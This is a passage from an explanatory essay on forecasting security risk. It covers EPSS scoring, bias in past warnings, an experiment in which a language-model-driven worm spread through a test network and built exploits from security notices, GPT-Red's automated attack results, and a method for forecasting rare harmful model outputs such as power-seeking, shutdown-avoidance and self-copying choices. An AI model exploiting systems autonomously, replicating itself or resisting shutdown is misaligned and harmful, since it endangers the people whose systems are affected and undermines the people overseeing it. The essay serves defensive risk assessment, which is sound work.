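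Code editors, for example, have many features, and agents gained access to most of them at about the same time. Marzouk found a few that an attacker could use. Someone who studied only those might conclude that old features usually become dangerous when companies add agents, although most of the editors' features did not.

Every harmful case involved something that gained access to new data or powers, but so did many harmless ones. For example, Google let unrestricted keys use each new API that a customer enabled, and Gemini is the one that caused trouble. To know how useful this warning sign is, researchers would need to count the times it appeared and no harm followed. If a reviewer flagged 200 features for this reason and 4 of them later caused harm, the sign would have been right 2% of the time, even if it had caught every harmful feature.

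The record of past predictions is also subject to selection bias. People still read Willison's posts partly because he turned out to be right, while equally confident warnings about other dangers may have been forgotten. Scoring predictions fairly would require a list of warnings collected before anyone knew the outcomes.

Hindsight bias makes past dangers look more obvious than they were. Once people know that the metadata service exposed a bank's credentials, they read an old complaint about that service as a forecast of the breach. Percival did this with his own 2016 post. Reading the original text and its date helps, but it doesn't correct for selection bias, because the warnings that didn't come true are still missing.

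### What the Exploit Prediction Scoring System measures

Records of flaws with a CVE include those that attackers haven't exploited as well as those they have. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST runs along with CVSS, uses these records to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the original model, which was designed to predict attacks within a year of a software flaw's disclosure. EPSS now gives the probability of an attack within the next 30 days, updated daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of the model's inputs: the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, how much people discuss it online and whether anyone has published code for attacking it.

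EPSS learns which of these features were common among flaws that attackers later used. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the third version of EPSS learned from 6.4 million recorded attempts to exploit flaws and performed 82% better than earlier versions. That figure compares versions, so it doesn't mean 82% of the predictions come true.

FIRST has cited research that found only 2% to 7% of published flaws are ever seen being exploited in real attacks. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed. On those figures, predicting "no attack" for every flaw would be right at least 93% of the time but would identify none of the flaws that are attacked.

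For this reason, researchers judge EPSS by two other measures, which *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a company would have selected for repair. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will exploit 50. If it repairs 100 flaws, including 40 of those 50, its coverage is 80% and its efficiency is 40%. Repairing all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but reduce efficiency to 5%.

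The third version's developers found that it beat CVSS on both measures. It also did better than two simpler strategies: repairing only the flaws on a US government list of those already exploited, or only those with an attack in Metasploit, a popular testing toolkit. FIRST publishes the daily scores but not the underlying data or the model's code, so outsiders can't fully check these results.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide to re-rating

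EPSS only scores vulnerabilities that have a CVE, so it can't score most of the cases in this study. Forgotten domain records don't have a CVE, and neither did Google's keys when Google considered their behaviour intended.

Even when a flaw has a CVE, EPSS does not measure how much harm an attack would do or what defences a particular company has. On any given day, the Jira flaw had the same EPSS score for a server that exposed cloud credentials as for one that exposed nothing of value. Likewise, the Excel flaw's low score did not reflect what attackers could obtain through Copilot's agent if they succeeded.

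Forecasts based on past attacks can also miss changes that make a feature more dangerous. A model trained on attacks from before 2012 would have underestimated the danger of SSRF once Amazon put credentials in the metadata service, because the old records could not reflect that change. The data would have reflected it only after attackers noticed the change and someone recorded what they did.

Daily updates shorten that wait, so a sudden rise in a flaw's score may be a good early sign that attackers have found a new use for it. This works only if someone detects the attacks, and planted emails are harder to detect than most break-ins to servers.

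### Attackers' agents and low-rated flaws

Attackers who use agents could also make low-rated flaws more dangerous. A flaw may get a low rating because it reveals little or takes several steps to exploit. Many such flaws are safe in practice because they aren't worth a skilled person's time. An agent that can work cheaply for hours could make them worth exploiting, especially if it can combine several.

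The best academic evidence from 2026 is an experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The researchers released a worm controlled by a language model into a test network and let it operate without human help for seven days per run. It examined each machine to find a way in, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

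The worm also used three flaws that researchers had disclosed only after the model's training ended. It developed its attacks from the public security notices. This could weaken one of the clues EPSS relies on, which is whether anyone has published code for attacking a flaw. A lack of published code has usually been mildly reassuring, because most attackers would need to write their own. It is less reassuring if an agent can write that code from the notice alone, within days.

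The worm ran on a test network, so the results don't show how it would fare against real defenders. They also don't separate low-rated flaws from serious ones. The experiment supports the claim that attacks are getting cheaper, but it only indirectly supports the claim that low ratings are out of date.

Companies have published more directly relevant evidence, but it is less independent. Datadog's account of agents that combine exposed metadata with other ordinary weaknesses is the most relevant, because it describes intrusions rather than tests. Silent Push's AI-assisted search for forgotten domain records was a test. Both companies sell protection against these problems. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. This suggests that automated attackers have a large advantage, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red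 for exactly this task and used far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

Flaws that are easy to combine are a particular problem for CVSS, which usually rates each flaw separately. A company that repaired only its critical flaws might have left all three of SearchLeak's weaknesses in place. If agents are making such combinations more common, a growing share of the flaws that attackers use should have low or medium scores. FIRST could check this with the EPSS data, since it has both the CVSS scores and the records of attacks.

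### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

EPSS covers flaws in software, not unwanted model behaviours such as overreach. Developers usually test for these behaviours with hundreds or thousands of questions. People may then send the model billions of requests a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the test can still occur often in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict rare harmful answers. A model's answers vary, so even a question it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The paper estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, called the elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether one appeared.

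Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of questions is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern. They convert each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest questions, the score and the share of questions that reach it lie roughly on a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

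Here 1/n is the share of questions with at least that score. The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a much larger n.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. Under the method, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, even though a developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers.

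The researchers tested this method on questions that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. In a wider set of tests, they used 100 to 1,000 questions to make predictions for up to 90,000, and their predicted probability for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

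The average error in those tests was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. Most of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This is useful because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

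The method also worked fairly well for behaviour closer to overreach. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

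The researchers' largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would have cost too much. They expect the line to continue beyond that range but have not shown that it does.

The method also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of questions, and warn that attackers adapt and that people start using models in new ways as the models improve. Re-rating usually involves this kind of change. For example, a chatbot given access to email starts reading text from strangers, which an earlier test would not have included.

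None of Anthropic's tests before the break-ins reproduced the conditions in which the models went wrong, so extrapolating from them would only have predicted how the models behaved in situations like those tested.

The method forecasts how often a behaviour will occur, but adding tools often changes how much harm each occurrence does. A model that ignores an instruction in one session out of 10,000 may do so at the same rate after it gains access to a live database, though each lapse could then destroy someone's records.

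Developers can reduce the first problem by drawing their questions from a small trial of the new product, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as people use it. If a company repeated the test each time it gave an agent a new tool, it would be measuring the agent it was about to release, but it would still need to judge separately what that agent could damage.
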